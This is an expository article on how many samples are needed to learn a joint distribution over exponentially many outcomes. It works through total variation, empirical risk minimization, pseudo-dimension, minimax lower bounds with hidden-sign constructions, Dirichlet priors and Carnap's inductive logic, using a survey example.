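# How many samples it takes to learn a distribution over exponentially many joint outcomes

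## Joint outcomes, samples and what counts as learning a distribution

A joint probability distribution over several variables gives a probability to every combination of their values. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists estimate such distributions from samples, which are past observations that each record all the variables. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in the worst case so does the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate. For n variables with k values each, estimating the distribution to within an error of ε then takes on the order of k^n/ε² samples. If the variables are independent, about nk/ε² samples are enough, provided that the estimation method uses the independence. But people often collect samples to make a decision, such as what price to charge, and a good decision can require far fewer samples than a good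 estimate of the whole distribution.

A *joint outcome* is one complete assignment of values to all n variables, and there are K = k^n of them. In a questionnaire with 20 yes/no questions, one respondent's full set of answers is a joint outcome, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets. A distribution over them has 1,048,575 free parameters, one fewer than the number of outcomes because the probabilities must sum to 1. The outcomes with nonzero probability make up the distribution's *support*.

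The *marginal* of a variable is its distribution regardless of the other variables, such as the probability of a yes to question 7 whatever the respondent answers elsewhere. Twenty numbers describe all 20 marginals, but many different joint distributions share the same marginals. In an example from Pollock's *Probable Probabilities* (2007), one proposition has probability 0.7 and another has probability 0.6, and the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. It cannot be lower than 0.3 because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 more than 1, and it reaches 0.6 when the first proposition is true whenever the second is.

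Two propositions are independent when the probability of both equals the product of their probabilities, here 0.42, so their separate probabilities determine the joint one. A *product distribution* is a joint distribution whose variables are all independent, so multiplying marginals gives the probability of any joint outcome. For the questionnaire, 20 parameters then fix all 1,048,576 probabilities; in general, n(k − 1) parameters replace k^n − 1. Pollock observes that people who work with probabilities assume independence almost universally, and often apologetically, unless they have a reason not to. Without it they could rarely compute anything. Pollock credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with noticing how quickly the number of probabilities to specify grows without independence: 300 yes/no propositions have about 10^90 joint outcomes, more than the estimated number of elementary particles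 in the universe.

### Two estimates from the same samples

Suppose that m respondents, chosen independently from the same population, fill in the questionnaire. The *joint empirical distribution* gives each joint outcome its observed frequency among the m samples. The *product empirical distribution*, on which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions*, built their learning method, takes each variable's observed frequencies separately and multiplies them. With two questions and four respondents, who answer yes-yes, yes-yes, yes-no and no-no, the estimates already differ:

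| Joint outcome | Joint empirical | Product empirical |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| yes, no | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| no, yes | 0 | 1/8 |
| no, no | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The product estimate assigns probability 1/8 to a combination that nobody gave. This is reasonable if the two answers are independent. If they are not, the product estimate stays wrong no matter how many people respond.

The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, where an event is any set of joint outcomes. In the table, the largest difference is for the event that the two answers agree, which has probability 3/4 in one column and 1/2 in the other, so the distance is 1/4. Half the sum of the absolute differences over individual joint outcomes gives the same number (Canonne, 2020, *A short note on learning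 discrete distributions*). The four differences in the table are 1/8 each, so half their sum is 1/4. The sum is halved because both columns add up to 1, so any excess one distribution has on some outcomes is matched by an equal shortfall on the others, and the sum counts both the excess and the shortfall.

### Sample complexity and lower bounds

An unlucky run of respondents can mislead any method, so a guarantee needs two tolerances, an error ε and a failure probability δ. The *sample complexity* of a class of distributions is the smallest number of samples m with which some method comes within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution in the class. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (Lin, 2022) uses this definition and measures error in total variation. The sample complexity depends heavily on the class, which might contain all distributions over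 K outcomes or only the product distributions.

A *minimax lower bound* is a number of samples below which every method fails on some distribution in the class. That distribution can depend on the method and on the sample size m, and the bound does not imply that the method fails on most distributions or on the one at hand. For example, if everybody in the population gives the same 20 answers, the joint empirical distribution is exactly right after one respondent.

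The distribution that causes the failure may also change as m grows, so ordinary minimax bounds leave open how fast the error falls on any fixed distribution, as Antos and Lugosi (1998) pointed out in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, studied this question for a seller who sets the price of one item after seeing a sample of buyers' valuations. Earlier lower bounds for that problem used distributions with only two possible valuations. For example, if a buyer values the item at 2 with probability q and at 1 otherwise, a price of 1 always earns 1, while a price of 2 earns 2q on average, so the higher price is better when q exceeds 1/2. The seller posts whichever price would have earned more on the samples. If q is 0.6, the chance of posting the wrong price after 500 samples is below one in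 20,000. If q is 0.51, it is still about one in three, but the mistake costs only 0.02. For every sample size m, some q is close enough to 1/2 to keep the expected loss at around 1/√m. For any fixed q, however, the expected loss falls exponentially as m grows, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that this holds for all two-valued distributions.

However, the fast rate applies only to the choice of price. The error in the seller's estimate of q still shrinks more slowly, like 1/√m, so a decision can become reliable long before the probability estimates it depends on are accurate.

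The introduction to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) criticizes worst-case analysis more broadly, because real data are rarely worst-case and experiments show much faster learning than the theory predicts. This is a good reason not to treat k^n/ε² as a forecast for a particular data set, but the figure is still relevant for someone who wants a guarantee and knows nothing about the distribution in advance.

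### Total variation and every possible decision

Guo and colleagues describe a decision problem general enough to cover auctions, search and much else. Each strategy is a function that gives every joint outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the aim is to pick the strategy with the highest expected utility. Total variation distance suits this problem because two distributions P and Q are within ε of each other in total variation if and only if, for every function f with values in [0,1], the expectation of f under P is within ε of its expectation under Q. Lin uses this as a standard fact, and the proof is short.

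Suppose first that all such expectations agree to within ε. For any event S, let f equal 1 on the outcomes in S and 0 elsewhere. The expectation of f is then the probability of S, so P and Q agree to within ε on every event, and their total variation distance is at most ε.

Now suppose that the total variation distance is at most ε, and take any f with values in [0,1]. The difference between its expectations is

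E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ f(x)·(P(x) − Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all joint outcomes x. Let S be the set of outcomes to which P gives more probability than Q. Outside S every term is zero or negative, so dropping those terms cannot lower the sum. Inside S every difference is positive, so replacing f(x) by 1 cannot lower it either. What remains is P(S) − Q(S), which is at most ε. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction.

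So anyone with an estimate within ε of the truth in total variation can use it for any decision. Let g be the option that looks best under the estimate and h the option that is truly best. The true value of g is at least its apparent value minus ε, the apparent value of g is at least that of h, and the apparent value of h is at least its true value minus ε. The true value of g is therefore at most 2ε below that of h. This holds for any set of options, even if the set is infinite or the decision-maker thinks of the options only after the samples are in.

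Few decision-makers need that much. An insurer choosing among a handful of policies based on the questionnaire doesn't need accuracy on all the other functions of the 20 answers. Canonne notes that several other distances, like total variation, are defined as the largest gap in expectation over some set of functions, and that learning can take far fewer samples when the set is smaller. The Kolmogorov distance applies to outcomes arranged along a line and uses only events of the form "the outcome is at most a". For ε = δ = 0.05, 738 samples bring the empirical distribution within ε of the true one in this distance, whether the line has ten points or infinitely many.

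Some guarantees that need few samples are of little use. By a related inequality, about 2,950 respondents are enough to estimate the probability of every joint outcome to within 0.05. But an estimate of zero meets that guarantee for an outcome with a true probability of one in a million, and a million such errors can add up to a total variation distance close to 1.

### Comparing a fixed list of strategies

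A decision-maker with a fixed list of strategies does not need to learn the distribution. They can compute each strategy's average utility over the m samples and choose the strategy with the highest average, which learning theorists call *empirical risk minimization*. This works if all the averages are close to their true expectations at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive in two steps how many samples ensure this.

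The first step concerns a single strategy, fixed before anyone looks at the samples. Its utilities on the m samples are independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of such numbers strays from its expectation, puts the probability of a deviation greater than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2mε²). The second step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a list of N strategies, the chance that any average is off by more than ε is thus at most 2N·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

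m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 strategies and ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 40,000 is about 10.6, and dividing it by 0.005 gives about 2,120 samples. The number of joint outcomes does not affect this figure, because Hoeffding's inequality concerns only the utilities. In the 20-question survey, 2,120 respondents can exhibit at most 0.2 percent of the possible sets of answers, yet all 1,000 averages are probably right to within 0.05. Lengthening the list to a million strategies raises the number of samples needed to only about 3,500.

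By the same comparisons as before, the strategy with the best average is within 2ε, or 0.1, of the best on the list. Reducing that gap to 0.05 means halving ε, which raises the requirement to about 8,480 samples. The guarantee is also relative to the list, so if all 1,000 strategies are poor, the method finds one of the least poor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore treat the choice of list as a trade-off, since a longer list is more likely to contain a good strategy but takes more data to search.

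The formula also gives the number of samples needed to learn in total variation. Canonne applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to all 2^K events. The logarithm of 2^K is proportional to K, so the number of samples is on the order of K/ε², which is again k^n/ε².

### Infinite sets and pseudo-dimension

Many natural sets of strategies are infinite, such as the set of all positive prices, and ln(2N/δ) is then useless. The relevant quantity is instead the number of different patterns of success and failure that the strategies can produce. A set of strategies *shatters* d outcomes if each outcome can be given a threshold so that, for every one of the 2^d subsets of these outcomes, some strategy has a utility above the threshold on exactly the outcomes in that subset. The *pseudo-dimension* of the set of strategies is the size of the largest collection of outcomes that it shatters.

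Strategies that pay 1 when a single number v is at least some cut-off, and 0 otherwise, have pseudo-dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. Together they shatter any one value of v but no two values, because a cut-off low enough to pay on the smaller value also pays on the larger. A finite list of N strategies has pseudo-dimension at most log₂ N, since shattering d outcomes takes at least 2^d different strategies. The list of 1,000 therefore has pseudo-dimension at most 9.

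For utilities between 0 and 1 and a set of pseudo-dimension d, a number of samples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to make the averages of all the strategies accurate to within ε at once, on any distribution. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) uses this theorem to choose among algorithms for a computational task. The samples are past instances of the task, and broad families of simple heuristics have small pseudo-dimension.

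Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, applied it to an employer who must offer one contract to workers whose costs and abilities are unknown. If the contract pays the worker a fixed share of the proceeds, the employer can round the share to a multiple of ε and lose at most ε. With ε = 0.05, only 21 contracts remain, however varied the workers are. Contracts that set a separate payment for each possible result have a pseudo-dimension that grows roughly in proportion to the number of results. Utilities must also be bounded. If payments can be arbitrarily large, the pseudo-dimension stays of the same order, but Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough.

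The pseudo-dimension can be as large as K. The set of all functions from the K joint outcomes to [0,1] shatters the full set of outcomes, so the theorem again gives K/ε². Some single decision problems also need on the order of K samples. One example is predicting the answer to a 21st question from the answers to the first 20, when any prediction rule is allowed. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's "no-free-lunch" theorem states that for every learning method with fewer than K/2 samples (here 524,288), there is a distribution on which some rule predicts perfectly, but the method has at least a 1/7 probability of choosing a rule that is wrong at least one time in eight. This is because the method has seen at most half of the possible sets of 20 answers and, since any rule is allowed, has no information about the correct prediction for the rest.

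## An arbitrary distribution over all joint outcomes

If nothing is known in advance about a distribution over K joint outcomes, the number of samples needed to learn it in total variation is

Θ((K + log(1/δ))/ε²).

The Θ means that the true number of samples lies between two constant multiples of this expression. Canonne calls the result folklore and wrote a short note giving simple proofs. The theorem does not mention variables, but it applies to joint distributions because, as Lin points out, a joint distribution over n variables with unrestricted dependence is an arbitrary distribution on K = k^n points. Ignoring constant factors, the 20-question survey with ε = 0.1 needs K/ε², or about 10^8, respondents.

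The theorem combines an upper bound, which the joint empirical distribution achieves, with a lower bound that applies to every method.

### Why K/ε² samples are enough

Let P be the true distribution and P̂ the joint empirical distribution from m samples. The number of times that an outcome x turns up follows a binomial distribution, so P̂(x) equals P(x) on average and has variance P(x)(1 − P(x))/m. The average size of an error is at most the square root of its average square, so |P̂(x) − P(x)| is on average no more than √(P(x)/m). Total variation distance is half the sum of these errors over all outcomes, which gives

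E[TV(P̂, P)] ≤ (1/(2√m)) · Σ √P(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of square roots is largest when all K outcomes are equally likely. It then equals K·√(1/K) = √K, and therefore

E[TV(P̂, P)] ≤ ½·√(K/m).

With m = K/ε² samples, the average error is at most ε/2.

This calculation relies on rare outcomes having small errors. *compx270 Solution 11* (2024), a set of worked tutorial exercises, shows how much larger the sample size becomes when a calculation ignores this. If each of the K estimated probabilities has to be within 2ε/K of the truth, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of order (K²/ε²)·log(K/δ), which is more than 10^14 respondents for the survey. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each observation is 0 or 1, so its bound has to hold even if every outcome has a variance of 1/4, like a fair coin. But an outcome with probability 1/K has a variance of only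 about 1/K, and because probabilities sum to 1, at most two outcomes can have a variance close to 1/4.

Even when the average error is small, unlucky samples can produce a large error. By McDiarmid's inequality, if changing any one of m independent samples changes a function of them by at most c, the function exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). Replacing one respondent moves an estimated probability of 1/m from one joint outcome to another, so the total variation distance changes by at most 1/m. Setting c = 1/m and t = ε/2 gives a probability of at most exp(−mε²/2), which is at most δ once m is at least 2·ln(1/δ)/ε².

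So K/ε² samples keep the average error below ε/2, and 2·ln(1/δ)/ε² samples keep the deviation from the average below ε/2. The larger of the two numbers is enough for both, which is why the theorem has K + log(1/δ) rather than K·log(1/δ). For the survey with ε = 0.1, controlling the average takes 105 million respondents, while controlling the deviation takes only about 600 at δ = 0.05 and about 2,800 at δ = one in a million. With 105 million respondents, the chance of an error above 0.1 is already at most exp(−524,288). Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, would require K/(4ε²δ²) samples, or 100 times as many respondents at δ = 0.05.

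The constants can be improved. Canonne's other proof, by a union bound over all 2^K events, gives (K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), or about 36 million respondents. *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) and *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) give the best possible constant. As m grows with K fixed, the worst-case average error of the best method approaches √((K − 1)/(2πm)), and the joint empirical distribution attains this limit. By this formula, an average error of 0.1 requires about 17 million respondents with 20 questions and about 17 billion, roughly twice the world's population, with 30.

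Some distributions are much easier to learn. Only outcomes with positive probability contribute to the sum of square roots, so the size of the support can replace K in the upper bound. If the population gives only 1,000 different sets of answers, 100,000 respondents bring the average error down to 0.05, even if nobody knows beforehand which sets occur. A limit on the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, helps much less. Han and colleagues show that if the entropy is at most H and the number of outcomes is unlimited, the worst-case average error of the joint empirical distribution shrinks only like H/ln m, so halving the error requires squaring the number of samples.

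### Pairs of outcomes with hidden signs

The lower bound requires a family of distributions that are hard to tell apart from samples, but far enough apart that confusing them leads to a large error. The standard construction starts from the uniform distribution, which gives every outcome probability 1/K, and groups the outcomes into K/2 pairs. (If K is odd, one outcome stays unpaired.) Each pair has a hidden sign. If the sign is plus, the first outcome has probability (1 + γ)/K and the second has (1 − γ)/K, and if it is minus, the two probabilities are swapped. Here γ is a small multiple of ε, so the shift within each pair is of order ε/K. The total probability of a pair is 2/K whatever its sign. Each of the 2^(K/2) patterns of signs gives a different distribution.

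In the survey, two sets of answers could form a pair if they differ only on the 20th question. The first 19 answers are then independent fair coin flips. The 20th leans towards yes or no, and a separate hidden sign determines the direction for each of the 524,288 possible sets of 19 answers. Knowing the direction for one set doesn't help predict it for another.

#### Wrong signs and total variation

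Suppose that two distributions in the family differ in h signs. In each of the h pairs, both outcomes have probabilities that differ by 2γ/K, which adds 4γ/K to the sum of absolute differences and half of that to the total variation distance. The distance between the two distributions is therefore 2γh/K, which reaches γ when all K/2 signs differ.

Hedging between the two signs, for example by giving both outcomes in a pair probability 1/K, doesn't help. Suppose that fair coin flips determine the signs, and let q be the probability that the best guess of a sign, made after seeing the samples, is wrong. The two possible versions of a pair are 2γ/K apart, so by the triangle inequality, an estimate's errors on that pair under the two signs must add up to at least 2γ/K. Given the samples, the expected error on the pair is then at least 2γ/K times the probability of the less likely sign. That probability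 is q on average, and there are K/2 pairs, so the average error of any method is at least γq.

This is an average over all sign patterns, so for every method, at least one pattern gives an average error of γq or more.

#### What one sample reveals about a sign

A sample falls into a given pair with probability 2/K. When it does, it is equivalent to one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + γ)/2 or (1 − γ)/2, depending on the pair's sign. Samples that fall elsewhere carry no information about that sign.

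The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly such observations favour the true hypothesis over a false one. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observed outcome. For the two coins it equals γ·ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), or about 2γ² when γ is small. A sample falls into the pair with probability 2/K, so the divergence per sample is about 4γ²/K, which is of order ε²/K. Divergences add over independent samples, so the total for m samples is about 4mγ²/K.

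A small divergence makes the sign hard to guess, because by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their divergence. Here the two distributions are those of all m samples when the sign is plus and when it is minus. The best guess of the sign is wrong with probability q = ½·(1 − their distance), so if the accumulated divergence is at most 1/2, the distance is at most 1/2 and q is at least 1/4. This holds even for a guesser who knows all the other signs.

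Now let γ = 4ε. As long as q is at least 1/4, the average error γq is at least ε. For ε up to 1/8, the accumulated divergence stays below 1/2 whenever

m ≤ K/(141·ε²).

With so few samples, every method gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average, compared with half for blind guessing. Learning the distribution therefore takes at least on the order of K/ε² samples.

#### The same argument with coins

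The construction amounts to K/2 coins, each with a bias γ of order ε in an unknown direction. After N tosses of one coin, chance typically moves the number of heads about √N/2 away from N/2, while the bias moves it by γN/2. The bias is distinguishable from chance only when N is larger than about 1/γ². Each sample is one toss of one randomly chosen coin, so tossing all K/2 coins that many times takes on the order of K/ε² samples.

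For example, let γ = 0.4, so that every coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3. With 1,048,576 respondents, each of the 524,288 coins gets two tosses on average, and about one coin in seven gets none. The best guess for each coin is the side that came up more often, with ties broken at random, and this guess is wrong for 29.7 percent of the coins. Every method therefore has an average error of at least 0.4 × 0.297, or about 0.119, on some distribution in the family, so a million respondents are too few for ε = 0.1. With the exact constant, the number needed is about 17 million. The coin argument therefore gives the right dependence on K and ε, but its bound is more than ten times too low.

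As in the pricing example, the hardest case changes with the sample size. With 100 times as many respondents, it would have γ near 0.04. Han and colleagues also consider K and m growing together. If m grows more slowly than K, no method brings the worst-case error to zero.

### From an average error to a failure probability

The theorem concerns the probability of a large error, but the lower bound so far concerns only the average error, which could be large because of rare but very large errors. To rule this out, we replace the method's estimate with the distribution in the family closest to it, which at most doubles the error by the triangle inequality. The new error is never more than γ = 4ε, and its average is still at least ε because the lower bound applies to every method. These two bounds imply that the new error is at least ε/2 with probability at least 1/7. The original error is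 therefore at least ε/4 with probability at least 1/7. Renaming ε/4 as ε changes only the constant in K/ε².

The log(1/δ) term comes from distributions with only two outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The majority of m tosses falls on the wrong side with probability roughly exp(−2mε²), so reducing that probability below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) tosses. *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (Leland and Choi, 2026) cites a lower bound of ln(2/δ)/(5ε²) for any method that estimates a coin's bias, which is 74 tosses for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. An arbitrary distribution over K outcomes may put all its probability on two of them, so the coin's requirement applies for every K. A method that handles all distributions must therefore meet the larger of two requirements, one for the hidden signs and one for the single coin. The larger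 is at least half their sum, which gives the lower bound of order (K + log(1/δ))/ε².

### Assouad's lemma and Fano's method

Assouad's lemma generalizes the argument with hidden signs to any family of distributions indexed by a list of signs, provided each wrong sign adds at least a fixed amount to the error. The average error is at least a constant times that amount, multiplied by the expected number of wrong signs among the best guesses. In *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2020) give a version for distances that are not a sum of one contribution per pair, with a bound that is weaker by a factor of two.

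Leland and Choi describe the lemma as a way to build a hard family from many separate choices, each slightly changing a starting distribution. They apply it to probabilistic circuits, which build a joint distribution by adding and multiplying simpler ones. They shift pairs of the circuit's parameters up and down. Their lower bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of K, and a circuit can have far fewer parameters than joint outcomes.

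*Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) uses the paired outcomes to study data sets that mix real samples with synthetic ones drawn from an earlier estimate of the distribution, without marking which are which. If only a share α of a batch is real, the difference that a hidden sign makes to a toss shrinks from γ to αγ. The information per toss depends on the square of this difference, so it is multiplied by α². Under fairly mild conditions, a batch of m samples is then worth α²m real ones, up to constants. For example, a million samples, 100,000 of them real, would count for about 10,000 real ones.

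Fano's method is the main alternative to Assouad's lemma. The learner has to identify the true distribution from a list of M candidates, rather than guess signs one at a time. If any two candidates are far apart in total variation but have divergence at most β per sample, the learner needs at least on the order of (log M)/β samples. Acharya and colleagues state the bound in this form. To apply it here, one chooses a set of sign patterns in which any two differ in at least a fixed share of the signs. Such a set can be exponentially large in K, so log M is of order K. The divergence between two patterns is at most about 2γ², which is of order ε², so the bound is again of order K/ε².

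van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, wrote out a proof based on Fano's inequality because they could not find one in the literature with all the details. They consider only distributions so close to uniform that every outcome has a probability between 1/(2K) and 3/(2K), since a known bound for the set of all distributions does not lead to the right rate. Their theorem covers sample sizes above about K²/3, or 4 × 10^11 respondents for the survey, and its constant is 4 × 10^−6, which they expect to be far from the best possible. For total variation, the paired construction is simpler and also works for much smaller samples. Kullback–Leibler loss, the main subject of their paper, needs different estimates, because it is infinite whenever an outcome that can occur has an estimated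 probability of zero.

### When only the largest error on a single outcome matters

If the estimate only has to get each joint outcome's probability right to within ε, Canonne shows that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient. According to Acharya and colleagues, getting the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true probabilities down to ε also takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, whatever K is.

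Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz (2026), in *Improved Distribution Estimation in ℓ∞*, identified a fair coin as the hardest case for the single-outcome measure, up to a constant factor. Over all distributions, including those with infinitely many outcomes, the worst-case average of the largest error is of order 1/√m, and a fair coin reaches that order. The estimated frequency of an outcome with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m), which is largest at p = ½. More outcomes give more chances for a large error, but they also make the individual errors smaller, and the second effect is stronger. For j equally likely outcomes and large m, the largest error is of order √(ln(j + 1)/(jm)), which decreases as j increases from 2.

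This guarantee is useful for finding common outcomes, such as any set of answers that at least a tenth of the population gives, but it is of little use for events that combine many rare outcomes. *compx270 Solution 11* compares the uniform distribution over K outcomes with the uniform distribution over half of them. No single probability differs by more than 1/K, but the total variation distance is 1/2. In the survey, the first distribution could describe a population in which all 20 answers are fair coin flips, and the second a population in which everybody answers yes to question 1 and flips coins for the rest. The probability of each complete set of answers differs by less than one in a million, but the probability of a yes to question 1 is 1/2 in the first population and 1 in the second.

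The single-outcome error therefore depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If an analyst keeps only the answer to question 1 from each questionnaire, the largest difference in the example rises from 1/K to 1/2. Merging outcomes never increases total variation distance, because every event in the coarser description is also an event in the finer one.

The paired distributions show the same weakness. With γ = 0.4, the uniform distribution gives every set of answers a probability within 4 × 10^−7 of its true probability, whatever the hidden signs are, but its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.2.

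### Dependence in the hard distributions

Almost none of the distributions in the paired construction have independent variables. In the survey, every distribution in the family gives each set of answers a probability of either (1 + γ)/K or (1 − γ)/K. A product distribution in which two questions each have a likelier answer gives sets of answers at least three different probabilities, depending on whether they contain both likelier answers, one or neither. A product distribution can therefore belong to the family only if exactly one question has a likelier answer. There are 20 choices of question and two of answer, so at most 40 of the 2^524,288 sign patterns give a product distribution. If the pairs differ only in the answer to question 20, only two patterns do.

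A method designed for independent variables would not have to handle the remaining patterns, and guessing which of 40 distributions is the true one takes few samples. The proof therefore gives a lower bound of order k^n/ε² only for methods that must allow for every possible dependence among the n variables, and does not establish how many samples independent variables require.

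## A Bayesian reasoner with a symmetric prior over all joint outcomes

A Bayesian reasoner starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the distributions that might be true, and updates it on the samples to obtain a *posterior*. The minimax bound concerns the worst distribution for each method, which the reasoner may consider too unlikely to prepare for. A prior can reduce the number of samples needed, but only if its assumptions about the distribution are roughly correct. A symmetric prior, which treats all K joint outcomes alike, can encode a guess about how many outcomes are common, but not about which outcomes resemble each other.

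### A prior over the hidden signs

The lower-bound proof for arbitrary distributions covers one kind of Bayesian reasoner, because it averages the error over hidden signs set by fair coin flips. Suppose a reasoner knows the pairs and the size γ of the bias, has a prior that treats the signs as independent fair coin flips, and updates without mistakes. The proof applies to any method, including theirs, so with K/(141ε²) samples or fewer their average error is still at least ε.

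In the survey with γ = 0.4, the reasoner's average error before seeing any data is 0.2. After 10,000 respondents, about 98 percent of the 524,288 pairs have not appeared, and the average error of the best possible estimate is 0.198.

The same reasoning works for any prior. Paninski's *Variational minimax estimation of discrete distributions under KL loss* (2004) uses the fact that the average loss under a prior never exceeds the worst-case loss, so every prior gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss of every method. The *least favourable* prior gives the highest bound. Conversely, Han and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can come arbitrarily close to any minimax method. A Bayesian with a more favourable prior expects a smaller error because they assume that hard distributions are rare. If that assumption is wrong, their actual error can be far larger than they expect.

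### Dirichlet priors

The standard symmetric prior is the Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter α > 0 for every outcome. With α = 1 it is uniform over all distributions on the K outcomes. Smaller values favour distributions concentrated on a few outcomes, and larger values favour distributions close to uniform. After m samples, the predictive probability of an outcome is

(count + α)/(m + αK),

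as if the reasoner had seen every outcome α times before the survey began. It is also a weighted average of the outcome's observed frequency, with weight m/(m + αK), and the uniform probability 1/K, with weight αK/(m + αK).

Suppose that 10,000 respondents all give different sets of answers. (Even if all sets were equally likely, about 48 pairs would match by chance, but this hardly affects the figures.) With α = 1, an observed set has predictive probability 2/1,058,576 and an unobserved one has half that. The 1,038,576 unobserved sets together have 98.1 percent of the probability, compared with 99.0 percent before the survey. With α = 1/K, the imaginary observations add up to just one, and the unobserved sets together have about 0.01 percent, so the reasoner is almost certain that the next respondent will repeat an earlier set of answers, although none of the first 10,000 did.

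That data set would have astonished the reasoner with α = 1/K. They expected only about ten different sets of answers among 10,000 respondents, and after the first respondent, they gave a probability of 1/2 that the second would repeat all 20 answers. The reasoner with α = 1 is less surprised but learns very little. Under their own prior, the survey reduces the expected total variation error of their estimate only from 0.368 to 0.366.

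The better choice of α depends on the population. If all sets of answers are equally common, the error after 10,000 respondents is about 0.01 with α = 1 and 0.99 with α = 1/K. If people give only 1,000 of the possible sets, all equally often, the error is about 0.99 with α = 1 and 0.13 with α = 1/K. If half the people give one of 1,000 common sets and the other half answer at random, the errors are about 0.49 and 0.59. In that case, the reasoner with α = 1 gives the common sets too little probability, and the one with α = 1/K gives the unobserved sets too little.

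A reasoner can also be uncertain about α and learn it from the number of repeated answers. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes one such method, the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, which averages over infinitely many Dirichlet priors to make the prior on the distribution's entropy nearly uniform. Under such a mixture, observing 10,000 different sets of answers would be strong evidence against α = 1/K. But a mixture of symmetric priors is still symmetric, so every unobserved set has the same predictive probability, however much it resembles the observed ones.

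### Carnap's inductive rules

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap arrived at the same formula from logic. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) treats probability as a relation between sentences, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. This degree is 1 if the evidence logically implies the hypothesis, and otherwise measures how far the evidence goes towards implying it.

Carnap's formal language has names for individuals and predicates for their properties. A *state-description* specifies whether each predicate applies to each individual. Carnap gives the state-descriptions positive weights that add up to 1. The degree of confirmation of a hypothesis is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which both the hypothesis and the evidence are true, divided by the total weight of those in which the evidence is true.

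To choose the weights, Carnap first requires symmetry between individuals, so that exchanging their names changes nothing. He avoids the general principle of indifference, which gives two hypotheses equal probability whenever the evidence favours neither, because it leads to contradictions. His preferred function, c*, gives the same total weight to every *structure-description*, which states only how many individuals there are of each kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, four individuals and one predicate B give 16 state-descriptions but only five structure-descriptions, one for each possible number of Bs. Each structure-description gets weight 1/5. The only state-description with four Bs therefore gets the whole 1/5, while the four with three Bs get 1/20 each. If the first three individuals are B, the probability that the fourth is too is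 (1/5)/(1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5. The Dirichlet formula with α = 1 and K = 2 gives the same result, (3 + 1)/(3 + 2).

With n predicates there are K = 2^n kinds of individual, one for each combination of properties. In the survey, the respondents are the individuals, the questions are the predicates and the sets of answers are the kinds. Carnap later generalized c* to a family of rules with a parameter λ:

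(count + λ/K)/(m + λ).

This is the Dirichlet formula with λ = αK. So c* has λ = K, and α = 1/K gives λ = 1. With λ = 0, the rule gives the joint empirical distribution. As λ grows without limit, the prediction approaches 1/K regardless of the evidence.

These rules also follow from assumptions about prediction alone. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) gives a derivation that goes back to W. E. Johnson. It assumes that the order of observations does not matter, that every finite sequence of observations has positive probability, and that the predictive probability of a kind depends only on its own count and the total number of observations. If there are at least three kinds and the observations are not independent, the predictions must follow the Dirichlet formula, although α may differ from kind to kind.

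None of these assumptions determines λ. In 1952 Carnap wrote that a person could use an inductive method for a while and then exchange it for a better one, as with a saw or a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later preferred to choose a method on theoretical grounds. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis considered a test that uses each method to estimate the accuracy of every method, including itself. A method passes if, by its own estimates, no other method is more accurate. Under certain assumptions, exactly one value of λ passes, but sometimes that value is 0, which Lewis considered unreasonable to adopt.

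### Evidence about similar kinds

Suppose that all 10,000 respondents answered yes to question 20, and that the next respondent's first 19 answers form a combination nobody has given before. Both possible complete sets of answers have a count of zero, so a symmetric Dirichlet prior gives each answer to question 20 a probability of exactly 1/2, whatever α is. With α = 1/K, the reasoner was 99.995 percent sure of a yes before hearing the first 19 answers, and hearing them returns its prediction for question 20 to what it was before it had any data.

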